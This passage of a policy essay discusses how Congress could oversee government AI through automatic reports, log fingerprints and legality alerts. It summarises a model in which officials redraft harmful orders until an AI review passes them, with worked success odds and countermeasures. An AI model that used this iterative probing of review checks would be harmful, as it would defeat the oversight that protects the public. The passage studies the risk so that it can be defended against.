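The alert should also reach the committee without an official's permission. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff send urgent complaints to Congress through their inspector general and the head of their agency. In August 2019 a whistleblower used the law to report Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them, and they received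 it more than two weeks later.

### Secrecy, security and misuse

The executive would object that automatic reports override privilege and the president's control of his subordinates. The Justice Department objected on similar grounds to letting intelligence staff take secrets to Congress without permission. Masking lets officials claim privilege, and the list shows the committee what to challenge. Reports from secret systems could go only to the intelligence committees. A court might still find that some automatic disclosures go too far, especially those that reveal advice to the president.

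A central log of everything government AI does would also be an obvious target for spies, and somebody has already broken into CBO's email. Each agency could more safely keep its own full log and send Congress a daily "fingerprint", a short code calculated from the log. Changing one character in the log produces a different code, so a committee that later obtained the log could tell whether anyone had altered it. The fingerprint can't show that the original entries were true, or restore a log the agency has deleted. For the most dangerous systems, a sealed copy outside the agency would be worth the extra security risk.

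Alerts could easily overwhelm a committee. Suppose a system takes a million actions a week, 10 of them unlawful. If an alarm catches nine of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the committee gets nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones each week. Software could group the alerts by legal problem, so that staff read perhaps 20 summaries with examples.

A committee's majority could also misuse the reports by searching them for embarrassing facts about opponents or by ignoring abuses by a president of its own party. To limit such searches, routine reports could contain totals without names, and a committee could get an individual's records only through a subpoena. Sending the same reports to both parties would help keep the majority from ignoring abuses.

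### What a later government could learn

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how checks that make AI accountable under one government could help the next government learn to evade them.

To use AI in official decisions, an agency has to turn general laws into tests that its software can apply consistently. Peterson calls the boundary these tests set between actions that pass review and those that are flagged the "alignment surface". Peterson's model has three stages. The state first sets safeguards through laws and long-term investment. Agencies under pressure to modernise then choose how much to automate and how far to standardise the reviews. Finally, a new executive inherits the system and may try to use it to weaken democracy.

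An executive that runs on AI could break the law openly, but good records would make this easier to detect. It could also look for harmful instructions that pass the software's review. Suppose officials want to turn a licensing agency against the president's opponents. In the past, they would have needed many staff to cooperate. If software reviews their instructions instead, they can draft one, see whether it passes, change the wording and try again. They learn more from each attempt when the review is more consistent.

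Peterson's formula gives the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of being seriously harmful and passing review, and a harmful draft that passes has a 50% chance of lasting long enough to matter. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success. If officials try 20 drafts at one decision point, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% (1 − 0.995^20). The chance rises to about 50% with 20 drafts at each of seven decision points, and to about 87% with 20 drafts at each of 20 points.

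Under the threshold result, there is a limit to how much a country can safely automate for any level of risk it will accept. Standardising the reviews lowers the limit, and better safeguards raise it. If the acceptable risk in this example is 50%, the limit is six decision points. The seventh point raises the risk only from 45% to 50%, which is not the sharp rise beyond the threshold that Peterson describes. The risk would grow faster if each expansion also made the reviews more uniform, which Peterson expects.

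More rules and records can therefore help at first and do harm later. The first ones expose obvious abuses. Once those are rare, further standardisation deters few additional abuses but makes the boundary easier to learn. Temporary pressure to cut costs could push a government past the limit, and later governments might undo only part of the change because rebuilding the system is expensive.

This is a theory, and Peterson doesn't estimate any of the probabilities using data from real governments. But Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, disputed actions that pass review will be more common where AI reviews are widespread and standardised. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might remove enough legal ambiguity to cancel the effect.

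Peterson proposes limiting how many drafts political officials can submit, separating the people who test proposals from those who carry them out, and making harmful decisions quicker to challenge and reverse. In the example with 20 decision points, cutting the drafts at each point from 20 to five lowers the risk from 87% to 39%. If faster appeals also cut a harmful action's chance of lasting from 50% to 10%, the risk falls to about 10%.

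Congress need not give up logs. Peterson distinguishes records that help overseers, which reduce the risk, from standardised feedback that helps insiders. Legality alerts are probably the most vulnerable of the four reporting ideas, because officials could reword an instruction until it no longer triggered one. Congress could require the system to log every rejected draft, since officials would struggle to explain 20 nearly identical versions of one order. Congress could also make approvals expire a few months after each presidential inauguration, so that a new president would have to ask Congress again to keep the crime-finding system.
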